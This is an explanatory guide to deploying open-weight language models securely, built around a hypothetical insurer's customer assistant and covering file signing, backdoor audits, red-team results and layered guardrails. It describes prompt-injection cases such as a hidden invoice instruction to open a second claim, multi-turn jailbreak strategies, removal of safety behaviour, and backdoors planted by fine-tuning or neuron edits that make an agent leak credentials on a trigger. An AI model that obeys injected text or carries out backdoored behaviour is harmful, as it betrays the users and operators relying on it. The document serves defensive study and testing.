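# Deploying open-weight language models securely: guardrails, live monitoring and repeated red-teaming

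## What an open-weight model leaves to the organisation that runs it

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine what text it produces for a given input. The larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion weights in a file of only 60.8 GiB, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and it runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

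The *publisher* of a model is the organisation that trained it and released its weights. The *operator* is the organisation that runs it and offers it to users. A company that builds a closed model keeps the weights and usually offers the model through an online service, so it often fills both roles. With an open-weight model, the publisher and the operator usually have no connection to each other, and the operator takes on work that a hosted service would have included.

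*The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control as reasons to accept the responsibility of running an open-weight model, but adds that many organisations are not addressing the accompanying risks. On privacy, the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that a company that runs the model on its own servers need not send its prompts and data to a third party.

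A hypothetical insurer, for example, has downloaded an open-weight model and built a customer assistant on it. The assistant reads policy documents, can open a claim and handles one million conversations a month.

### A hosted service and a set of files

If the insurer had rented a hosted model, every customer message would have passed through the provider's machines. The provider could have filtered messages and replies, kept a log, closed the account of anyone who abused the service, and replaced the model with a corrected one overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these controls and points out that they depend on an interface the provider controls. Downloading the model removes that interface. Open-weight models often come as bare files, as *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*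 (Markovic, 2026) reports, and whoever holds the files can change or remove the model's safety behaviour.

Updates show the difference most clearly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues made the comparison. If someone finds a comparable fault in the insurer's model, the publisher can release a better version, but the old one will keep answering customers until the insurer hears about the new version, tests it and installs it.

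Publishers are fairly open about how much safety work they leave to the organisations that run their models. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss and trained the models to refuse illicit requests, but warned that some enterprises "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around its hosted products. It published a model card rather than a system card, explaining that other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. Other publishers leave more undone. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's view that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral's acknowledgement that its Large-2 model has no moderation mechanisms.

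The publisher supplies a model with some trained tendency to refuse requests, strong or weak, and the insurer supplies everything around it: filters, logs, customer accounts, usage limits, updates and staff who respond to incidents. Cooley warns that self-hosted deployments may also lack the indemnities that many hosted services offer, both for copyright claims and for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs.

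In return, the insurer can log whole conversations under its own rules. It can also inspect the model's internal values while the model generates text, which customers of a hosted service normally cannot do. And the insurer decides when its copy of the model changes, whereas a hosted provider may alter a model between one month's test and the next.

### Someone else's copy

All of these duties concern the insurer's own service. A person who wants the same model without safeguards does not need to attack the insurer's assistant, because the same files are available to everyone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sorts safeguards by how much control over the deployment each one requires. For open weights, this means that controls on inputs and outputs cannot constrain a malicious user who has direct access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute adds that people can strip the safeguards from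 such models "quickly and cheaply".

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on the repository Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies that others had repackaged for easy use. Because the copies sit in separate accounts and on separate sites, the model remains available even if the original is taken down. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications using such models and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious.

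An operator's defences do nothing about any of this, which affects where the insurer should spend its effort. If its assistant refuses to write a phishing email, the insurer avoids embarrassment and perhaps liability, but a determined fraudster can get the email from a stripped copy. A copy downloaded from the internet, however, doesn't contain the insurer's customer records and can't open a claim in its systems. Only the insurer's own assistant has that access, so its defences have the most to protect there.

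### Attacks, defences and how to count them

A *jailbreak* is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. For example, a customer jailbreaks the assistant by persuading it to explain how to make a staged burglary look convincing.

*Prompt injection* is text that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's message and any document it has to read all as text, with no reliable barrier between them. In direct prompt injection, the user writes the text, as when a customer tells the assistant to disregard the insurer's rules and print its hidden setup instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material the model reads. A repair invoice might contain an instruction in white lettering to open a second claim, and the customer who uploads the invoice may not know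 it is there. Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap in practice, since a direct injection is one way to achieve a jailbreak.

A *single-turn attack* uses one message, while a *multi-turn attack* is spread over several messages in a conversation and often starts harmlessly. The would-be burglar might first ask how adjusters assess a break-in, then which details they usually check, and only later how to arrange a room so that it passes. Each message may look harmless on its own. Chang and colleagues found multi-turn attacks two to ten times as successful as single-turn ones, which is why so much of the work on guardrails now concerns whole conversations.

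The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*: the share of attempted attacks, or of targeted harmful behaviours, that succeed within the allowed tries. The qualification about tries carries a lot of weight. Suppose a given jailbreak works on the insurer's assistant once in twenty attempts, and suppose for simplicity that the attempts are independent. With success probability $p$ per try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

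$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.05$, that gives 5% for one try, about 40% for ten and about 92% for fifty. A tester could report any of the three for the same assistant and attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how choices about attempts and how to add them up change the conclusions people draw from a single benchmark.

The choice of test prompts matters too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an earlier evaluation reached a misleading conclusion because its prompts did not represent conduct that the company's policy was meant to prevent. That evaluation reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The insurer would make the same mistake if it counted an answer to "how do I appeal a rejected claim?" as a successful attack.

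Once there are defences around the model, the tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detectors for Google's Gemini models, counts an attack as successful only if the monitor fails to flag it and a separate automated judge finds the reply harmful. That rule is sensible for the insurer, because a message that gets past a filter does no damage if the model then refuses it.

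The *false refusal rate* measures the opposite error. It is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, such as a question from a real burglary victim about what evidence to keep. Nearly all of the insurer's customers are honest, so if each conversation held one request, a false refusal rate of 1% would mean turning away close to 10,000 people a month.

A *guardrail* is a component outside the model's own training that inspects or changes the model's inputs or outputs. The insurer might run one that blocks any reply containing a policy number that does not belong to the customer in the conversation. Because that check needs to know who the customer is, it is a *context-aware guardrail*, which judges a message or reply together with the conversation, the user's permissions or the application's rules. *Live monitoring* means scoring and reviewing real use as it happens, so that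 someone can intervene. An analyst at the insurer might notice forty new accounts uploading near-identical invoices within an hour and stop those accounts from opening claims. *Red-teaming* means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find weaknesses. The insurer's security staff would write the invoice with the white lettering themselves and see how the assistant handles it.

### Where the recommendation comes from

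One source of the advice to combine these measures is the November 2025 report by Chang and colleagues at Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software. They attacked eight open-weight models from eight publishers and concluded that organisations should consider four remedies: adversarial training, context-aware guardrails against multi-turn attacks, real-time monitoring for anomalous interactions, and regular red-teaming. Adversarial training, which trains the model further on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them, is the only one of the four that alters the weights. A publisher can do it before release, and an operator can do it afterwards if it has the skill and the data.

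Chang and colleagues attacked models without added protections and measured how often the attacks succeeded. They did not repeat the attacks with a guardrail in place, or compare a monitored service with an unmonitored one. Their results are good evidence that an operator needs something more than the model, but do not show how well the four remedies work.

Cisco also sells the remedies. Its AI Validation tool, which ran the tests, is part of what it calls its "complete AI Defense solution", and the report states that the findings are meant to show, among other things, "the value of professional AI security solutions". Its list of best practices twice recommends third-party guardrails, but it also includes simpler measures that require no outside product, such as limiting how many requests a user can send, logging inputs and replies, and keeping the assistant's task narrow. Cisco's commercial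 interest doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but support for it has to come from tests of the remedies themselves.

A second piece of guidance followed eleven months later, when Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on 16 October. The two companies sort the risks into five categories, which Markovic lists as cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias, and they divide these into 30 risk types. The insurer could face risks in all five categories. The doctored invoice is a cybersecurity risk, and a reply that discloses a neighbour's policy is a data protection risk. Abusive text is a content risk. If a customer cancels other cover because the assistant sounded sure of itself, that is a human and AI interaction risk, and if the assistant questions some groups of claimants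 more closely than others, that is bias. A filter for jailbreaks would probably miss the last two, since neither involves an attacker.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also advise operators to verify where a model file came from before testing how the model behaves. They say that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk."

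That seems largely right for the insurer's own service. A forged instruction in an invoice threatens an assistant that can open claims whether the insurer rents the model or downloads it, and Casper and colleagues agree that jailbreaks can work on both open and closed models. But openness gives attackers one advantage, because anyone who learns which model the insurer uses can download it and practise attacks that the insurer's logs won't record. The sentence is weaker as a claim about risk to the public. Nobody can recall a released model, and anyone can strip its safeguards, however careful any one operator is.

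In July 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA joined more than 20 technology companies in urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) lists Cisco among the signatories too. Companies that oppose restrictions on the weights have a reason to attribute the risk to how the models are deployed.

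### The order of work

Before any customer sees the assistant, the insurer checks that the model file is the one the publisher released and tests how the model behaves under attack without any added defences. It then sets up the layers of defence, starting with what the assistant is permitted to read and do, because a guardrail failure matters less if the assistant can do little harm.

Next the insurer chooses the guardrails, some to judge the conversation as a whole and others to check a reply while the model is still writing it. Each guardrail produces a score, so the insurer has to set the thresholds at which the system blocks a message or calls in a person, and decide how many honest customers it is willing to inconvenience. Live monitoring becomes practical only after the insurer sets these thresholds, because they determine how many conversations its analysts have to review.

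The insurer red-teams the assistant before launch, then again on a schedule and after every change to the model, the guardrails or the assistant's permissions. It hopes to find each weakness before a fraudster uses it.

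## Checking the model before it goes live

The insurer's engineers have downloaded a model from a public repository. The download page names a publisher, but anyone could have uploaded the files. Someone may have compressed the model, trained it further or deliberately altered it, and it would probably still answer questions about household cover. So the engineers check the files before they attack the model, because test results are of little use if nobody knows which model produced them.

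### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a *hash*. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. If the publisher posts the hash of its file and the insurer computes the same hash from its own copy, the two files match.

A posted hash helps only if it comes from the publisher, and someone who can swap the model in a repository can often swap the hash posted beside it. To address this, the publisher can add a cryptographic signature by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can still change the file and the hash, but can't produce a valid signature for the new hash.

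*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adapts the method to models. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The publisher lists the hash of every file in one manifest and signs the manifest. The insurer checks the signature, recomputes each hash from the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If any hash differs, the whole model fails the check. Because one signature covers all the files, the check also catches genuine weights paired with an altered tokenizer.

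The insurer should run this check right after the download and again just before the server loads the model into memory, because someone could change the file on the insurer's machines in between. An insider at the publisher could also alter the model after training ends but before it is signed. The signature would then cover the altered version, so CoSAI wants publishers to sign as early as they can. Secret keys can leak too, which is one reason for the growing use of short-lived signing certificates.

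The insurer also has to decide whose signatures to accept, because a valid signature from an unknown account proves only that the account signed the file. Even an accepted publisher's signature doesn't guarantee quality, since the publisher can sign a model that is biased, easily jailbroken or bad at reading policy documents.

NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Many models on public repositories have no signature, so the insurer also needs a procedure for those.

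### Files that can run code

Some model files can execute code as soon as a program opens them. The usual example is pickle, a format for saving Python data. If an attacker has put malicious code in a pickle file, that code runs on the insurer's server while the model is loading. Safer formats such as safetensors store the weights as plain numbers with a description of their layout, but they don't protect against code in separate files, such as the loading scripts some models need.

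Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that every model must pass before it enters a trusted system. The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures, scans the files, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why. In their worked example, a team downloads a third-party model with no signature, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists fixes, such as repackaging the model in a safe format or getting a signature. The team can also load the model on an isolated machine and watch for programs it shouldn't start or connections it shouldn't make.

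This design has a test plan but no results yet, so nobody knows how many malicious files such a gate would stop or how much legitimate work it would delay. But most of its parts are ordinary security practice, and the insurer can adopt them without waiting for the results.

### Models without a signature

Markovic reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise operators to record a model's integrity as an open risk if it has no signature. The operator still decides whether to deploy the model, but there is a record of who made the decision and when.

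The list of claims that Tan and colleagues want publishers to attach to a release also works well as a form for the insurer to fill in. It covers the model's name and version, its hash, any signer, the file format, any bundled code, the scan results with the versions of the scanning tools, a summary of tests, and the permissions the model needs to run. Even without a publisher's hash for comparison, the insurer can use its own hash to show later that the model serving customers is the one it tested, and to check within minutes whether it has a file that the publisher says was compromised.

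A model's weights carry some evidence of its origin. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit compares two models and estimates whether one descends from the other. It first compares their basic designs and, if the result is inconclusive, measures patterns in the weights that usually survive further training. In a test on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, the tool misjudged four. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers.

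The insurer could use this tool to catch a seller who claims to have trained a model from scratch but has modified someone else's. The tool would be much less useful against sabotage, because a copy with a few malicious changes still shares nearly all its weights with the original, and the tool would correctly report that the two are related.

### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, a customer's name or a date.

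The security company ProjectDiscovery built a model that misbehaves when a request contains a trigger phrase, to see how hard it was. Its researchers altered an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters for less than $50, according to the company's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026). The altered model responded correctly to all 50 ordinary test requests and misbehaved on all 50 that contained the trigger. When the researchers connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it handed over a project's credentials as soon as the trigger phrase appeared. "Abliterated" models are copies from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse, and many people download them without asking who made them. The same danger applies to any model that a third party has modified.

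Fifty correct responses out of fifty put the error rate on ordinary requests below about 6%, with 95% confidence. They provide no information about requests with the trigger, because none of the fifty contained it. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. If the trigger is a phrase of three words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10{,}000^3 = 10^{12}$ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a different one in each of a million conversations would cover one millionth of them. This is why Microsoft and NVIDIA put provenance first. They write, in a line that Markovic quotes, that no amount of behavioural testing "establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

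An attacker can also plant a backdoor without retraining the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 paper from Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted backdoors in three open-weight models by editing fewer than ten neurons in each. A neuron is one small unit of the network, and a single layer of one of these models has more than 12,000. On a 2026 mathematics competition, two edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B solved 65.4% and 65.8% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 65.8% for the original. On a set of 88 computer tasks, each edited version completed 37 and the original completed 41. An operator who had only the edited model would see nothing odd in those scores.

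The trigger in these experiments could be ordinary text anywhere in the model's input, including the output of a tool. For the insurer, it could be a reference number on an invoice. A prompt injection filter would be unlikely to block it, since a reference number contains no instructions.

### How well audits find edited weights

The insurer can look for backdoors in the weights instead of waiting for one to affect the model's answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented research towards a backdoor scanner for open-weight models. AI News reported that the method can detect backdoors but can't remove them, so an operator's main option is to discard a flagged model.

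In the November paper, Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. They gave each model to two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with up to two hours to inspect it and no clean copy for comparison. They also trained a simple statistical detector on five features of the weights and tested it on 66 models not used in training.

| Auditor | Edited models it caught | Clean models it wrongly flagged |
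|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) |
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |

GPT-6 Astra never called a model clean. It gave no verdict on the 102 clean models it didn't flag, which makes its low false alarm rate less impressive. Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 models, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones.

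Suppose that one downloaded model in a thousand has an edit of this kind. The statistical detector would flag about 98 of every thousand models, and only one of those would be edited. That false alarm rate would be too high for a filter that checks every customer message, but the insurer downloads a new model perhaps a few times a year. If the detector flags one, the insurer can fetch a fresh copy from the publisher or choose another model. At these rates, a clean result would also lower the chance of an edit from one in a thousand to about one in ten thousand.

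Those figures are optimistic for two reasons. The detector was tested on only 31 clean models, so its real false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. More seriously, every edited model was made from one of the same three originals by the same method, and three of the detector's five features are based on knowledge of that method. Nobody has shown that the detector would catch a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's, which came from further training. The attack results are also limited, because Zeng and colleagues mostly measured what the edited models would write next in recorded sessions, and did not let them act freely.

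Given the weakness of audits, they advise operators to use official releases with a traceable history, and they warn that a model's popularity is no evidence that it is safe. They also recommend keeping credentials and important systems out of the model's reach, logging what the model does and requiring approval for consequential actions. ProjectDiscovery's model could steal credentials because it was running inside an agent that could read files and connect to the internet. The same backdoor could do much less harm in an insurance assistant that can do neither.

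### Attacking the bare model

Once the insurer has confirmed which model it has, it can test how easily people can misuse it. It does this before adding any guardrails, so that it can see later how much each one contributes.

The study by Chang and colleagues is a useful example of such a test. They sent each of eight open-weight models 1,024 single prompts, drawn at random from Cisco's own collection. They then had another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, hold conversations with each one, mostly five to ten turns long, in pursuit of 96 harmful goals. For each goal it tried five strategies:

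- escalating gradually from harmless requests
- splitting a request into innocent-looking parts
- playing a role
- keeping the purpose ambiguous
- rewording a request after a refusal

The study reports 499 conversations across all models, but this is more likely the number for each model, because five strategies for each of 96 goals already make 480.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether the attacks had succeeded, so its mistakes could affect the results twice. The last column below uses the formula for repeated attempts to calculate the success rate for five to ten independent tries, if each try succeeded as often as a single prompt did.

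| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Gap in points | Expected from 5–10 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.81 | 71–92% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.32 | 60–84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.48 | 49–74% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.58 | 63–86% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.85 | 28–48% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.94 | 32–54% |
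| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.32 | 28–48% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.53 | 56–81% |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | 51.10 | 48–71% |

Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded more often than single-prompt attacks against every model tested. They were between 1.7 times (Gemma) and 8.5 times (Phi-4) as successful, slightly below the "2× to 10×" range given in the study's summary.

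### Safety training, size or extra tries

Chang and colleagues infer that the differences between models come largely from how much their publishers emphasised safety. They contrast Google, whose Gemma model resisted conversational attacks best, with Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, which they believe put capability first. That may be part of the explanation, but the table is consistent with others too.

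Gemma-3-1B-IT has one billion parameters, far fewer than the others. A model that small may lose track of a ten-message attack, or try to help and fail to write anything useful. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved its harmful goal, so these failures could be mistaken for caution. Gemma also gave in to 15.33% of the single prompts, which is worse than average. Strong safety training should have lowered that rate too, so this result also suggests that the model was incapable rather than cautious.

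Among the four models whose names state their size, the success rate of attacks in conversation rises with size, from 25.86% at one billion parameters to 39.66% at 20 billion, 86.18% at 32 billion and 87.02% at 70 billion. Phi-4, with 14 billion, doesn't fit this pattern. Each of these models comes from a different publisher, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Chang and colleagues suggest that future work test models of different sizes from the same family.

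The gap between single prompts and conversations has a similar problem, because a conversation gives the attacker more tries. According to the last column of the table, repetition alone could produce average success rates between 48% and 71%, and the observed average was 64.21%. DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-OSS fall within their expected ranges. Qwen is 12 points above its range, which suggests that something in the conversations besides repetition helped the attacker, and Gemma is 30 points below its range.

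This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of repetition. A model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a similar one, so the tries aren't independent, and the first messages of an escalating conversation are often not attacks at all. The single prompts and the conversations were also written for different goals. Still, the results don't establish that losing track of context accounts for most of the gap. Testing that would require an experiment that holds the number of tries constant and varies only what the attacker learns from each reply.

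If attackers succeed mainly through repetition, the insurer can do a lot by limiting attempts and suspending accounts after several refusals. If they succeed by building up a misleading context, it needs to buy a guardrail that reads the whole conversation. For the more resistant models, Gemma, GPT-OSS and Phi-4, the most successful strategy was rewording a request after a refusal, which suggests that persistence matters for them.

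### Closed models under the same pressure

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) reported a similar test of 15 closed models for Cisco in May 2026. It used 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The success rate of the multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.89% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. The average across the 15 models works out at about 28%, compared with 64% for the open-weight models.

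The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different prompts and the closed models were mostly newer. The scores of the open and closed models also overlap. Grok without reasoning and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%) did worse than half of the open-weight models. An insurer that chose a hosted model for its safety could easily have picked one easier to manipulate than GPT-OSS-20b.

Attacks on three of the closed models succeeded less often in conversation than as single prompts, by almost 35 points for Nova Lite. Extra turns can't reduce an attacker's chances if everything else stays the same, so the two sets of attacks must differ in some other way, perhaps in difficulty or in how well they suit a particular model. This is another reason not to attribute the whole gap to conversation.

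Multi-turn attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, half the rate for the full GPT-5.4 (24.68%). This fits the idea that a less capable model can be harder to exploit, but Anthropic's models don't follow the pattern. The attacks succeeded 13.53% of the time against the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11.16% against the large Opus 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

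The most useful result for an operator is that turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, cut its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. If the insurer tests its assistant with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money, the results no longer apply to the assistant that customers use.

Conley and Chang suggest reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. A gap that size is a sensible reason for a closer look, although seven of the eight open-weight models exceed it. They also suggest holding a release if the success rate rises by more than three points for any of the three most effective kinds of prompt or any of the three weakest types of content. This second rule needs a lot of data. They chose three points because it exceeds the margin of error on the full set of 2,006 prompts, but a single kind of prompt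 makes up only part of that set. If the insurer had 100 prompts of one kind and a 30% success rate, the margin of error on the change between two releases would be almost 13 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point rise, it would need roughly 3,700 prompts of that kind for each release, or somewhat fewer if it reused the same prompts.

### A test of cyber misuse

The Cisco tests covered many kinds of harm, while Scale, a company that tests AI models for clients, looked only at cyber misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September test in which six models received 1,849 single prompts written by people. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44%. Every closed frontier model stayed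 below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

That gap is wide, but it is between the worst performer and the closed models, so it doesn't show how a typical open-weight model would do. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that safeguards did little to impede its cyber evaluations of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

The insurer's assistant has no reason to write hacking tools, so a narrow scope and a simple topic filter would stop most such requests. Oathout and colleagues' scoring method is easier to reuse than their score. Their graders rate the request before seeing the reply, because a harmless reply can make a bad request look innocent. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. They score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as a working tool. They also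 write four increasingly risky versions of the same topic, to check that the model becomes more careful as the risk rises.

The insurer could do this with burglary. The mildest request would come from a victim asking what evidence to keep, and the riskiest from a fraudster asking for help staging a break-in. Questions about how adjusters assess a break-in and what makes them suspicious would fall in between. The model fails if it refuses to help the victim or if it coaches the fraudster.

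### What publishers leave untested

The evidence suggests that the insurer can't count on the publisher having already done most of this. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) looked at 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They argue that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. One of the 37 families met all four of the approaches they propose, and most met none.

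The four approaches are the reviewers' own standard, so a publisher that didn't meet it may still have tested its model in other ways. But even a careful publisher can't test the insurer's version of the model. The insurer may train the model further on claims correspondence (*fine-tuning*), or compress it by storing each weight less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. According to Markovic, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that both changes can weaken a model's protections without affecting its performance on tasks, so the insurer's usual quality checks could miss the damage. Both also change the files, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. In CoSAI's terms, the insurer has become a producer and has to sign the new version itself.

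### The insurer's go-live checklist

1. Download the model from the publisher's own account. Record the exact version, the date and the hash of every file.
2. Check the signature against a written list of accepted signers, both after the download and each time a server loads the model. If there is no signature, enter that as an open risk and name the person who accepted it.
3. Accept only file formats that can't run code. Read any scripts that come with the model, and load it for the first time on an isolated machine with no internet connection.
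4. Scan the weights for signs of a backdoor. If the scan flags the model, get a fresh copy or choose another model. If it doesn't, file the result as evidence and keep the assistant's permissions tight anyway.
5. Write attacks based on the insurer's own rules, such as revealing a neighbour's policy or coaching a false claim. Include harmless requests on the same subjects and count how many the model refuses.
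6. Run the attacks with the instructions and settings that customers will get, including the reasoning mode. Repeat each single prompt as many times as a conversation allows tries, so that the two rates are comparable.
7. Have people read a sample of the judge model's verdicts, including some attacks that it marked as failures.
8. Decide in advance how many successful attacks are acceptable and run enough tests to tell. If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 1%. With a thousand such attacks a month, that would mean ten successes.
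9. List the attacks that worked. The guardrails will have to stop these, and the same attacks can show whether they do.
10. After any fine-tuning, merging, compression or change of version, compute new hashes, sign the new files and repeat the scan and the attack tests. Keep the previous model ready until the new one has passed.

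## Arranging the layers around the model

The insurer now knows which model it has and which attacks work on it. It next needs to place other components around the model, so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next. The assistant has seven layers: login with a rate limit, an input filter, input hardening, the model, an output check, a permission check on tools, and a log.

Suppose a customer whose kitchen has flooded uploads a plumber's invoice and writes "Please add this to my claim," without noticing that the invoice contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to open a second claim.

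### From login to log

The login identifies the customer, and the rate limit counts how many messages the account has sent. Neither checks the message's content, so the invoice passes. These controls work instead against an attacker who sends fifty versions of the same request or floods the service with very long ones. They require little more computation than a database lookup.

The input filter checks text before it reaches the model. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues timed one in a customer-support chatbot that, like the insurer's assistant, answers from documents (*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, 2026). Comparing a message with known attack phrases took a median of 2.1 milliseconds, and a small classifier took another 18.4. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), similar phrase checks took less than one millisecond.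 A guard model, a language model trained to judge text, need not be much slower. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call, although one call in ten took about 60 milliseconds or more.

A filter that reads only what the customer typed will find nothing wrong with "Please add this to my claim." The insurer also has to filter the invoice text, which is easy to overlook. API7, which makes a gateway that sits between applications and models, warns in its documentation that its guardrails don't screen the file-upload routes. Even a filter that reads the invoice can miss the hidden line. Ahmed and colleagues examined 32 attacks that got past all their layers. Twelve used unfamiliar wording, eight gave the instruction as a hint instead of a command, and five built up over several messages. A classifier that reads the whole conversation might have caught those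 five.

Input hardening changes the text given to the model. *Spotlighting* puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. A *self-reminder* repeats the model's safety rules after the text. Both are simple string edits that take almost no time. They block nothing themselves, and they work only if the model follows the added instruction instead of the attacker's.

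The model receives the insurer's rules, the conversation, the markers and the invoice together. It takes up most of the processing time, typically 300 to 2,000 milliseconds according to Ahmed and colleagues. If the hidden line works, the model produces both a polite reply to the customer and a request to open a second claim.

The reply goes to the output check, which would catch another customer's policy number but lets through "I've added the invoice to your claim" because the sentence is harmless. In Ahmed and colleagues' chatbot, the output check took 29.2 milliseconds. A large guard model takes longer. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), checking with Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter model, raised the average time in insurance conversations from 6.03 to 6.41 seconds. The customer also has to wait for the complete reply, unless the check runs while the model is still writing.

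The request to open a claim goes to the permission check, which compares the name of the tool, the contents of each field and the identity of the logged-in customer with fixed rules. The insurer requires customers to confirm every new claim themselves, so the customer sees a question about a claim they never asked for, and declines. The permission check does not examine the text of the reply, so it would not stop one that explained how to fake a burglary.

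The log does not stop anything, but it lets an analyst work out later what happened. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) recommend recording not only prompts and replies but also the identifiers of documents the model read, the arguments it passed to tools, the user's approvals and the model version. Without the document's identifier, the analyst would see only that the model had sent a request for a claim nobody wanted. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logging took three milliseconds, compared with 310 for the model.

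Ahmed and colleagues' filters, hardening and output checks together added a median of 61.2 milliseconds of latency. Few customers would notice that, so speed is rarely a good reason to leave out a layer.

### When a layer stops working

When a layer stops working, it *fails open* if requests continue without it and *fails closed* if they stop. Some products fail open by design. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, documentation for its hosted Azure OpenAI Service, said that if the filter was down or too slow, the request would complete unfiltered. The only sign was an error message in the data returned with the reply. An operator who didn't check for it would have thought the filter had approved the text.

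The insurer runs its own layers, so it can decide in advance what each failure should do:

| Layer | What the insurer does if it stops working |
|---|---|
| Login and rate limit | Close the assistant until they work again |
| Input filter | Keep answering questions, but switch off the claim tool |
| Input hardening | Run a regular test that the markers reach the model, because replies continue as normal without them |
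| Model | Show an error, and don't switch to a backup model that nobody has tested |
| Output check | Hold the reply and offer the customer a person |
| Tool permission | Refuse every action |
| Log | Keep answering questions from a temporary local record, but refuse every action |

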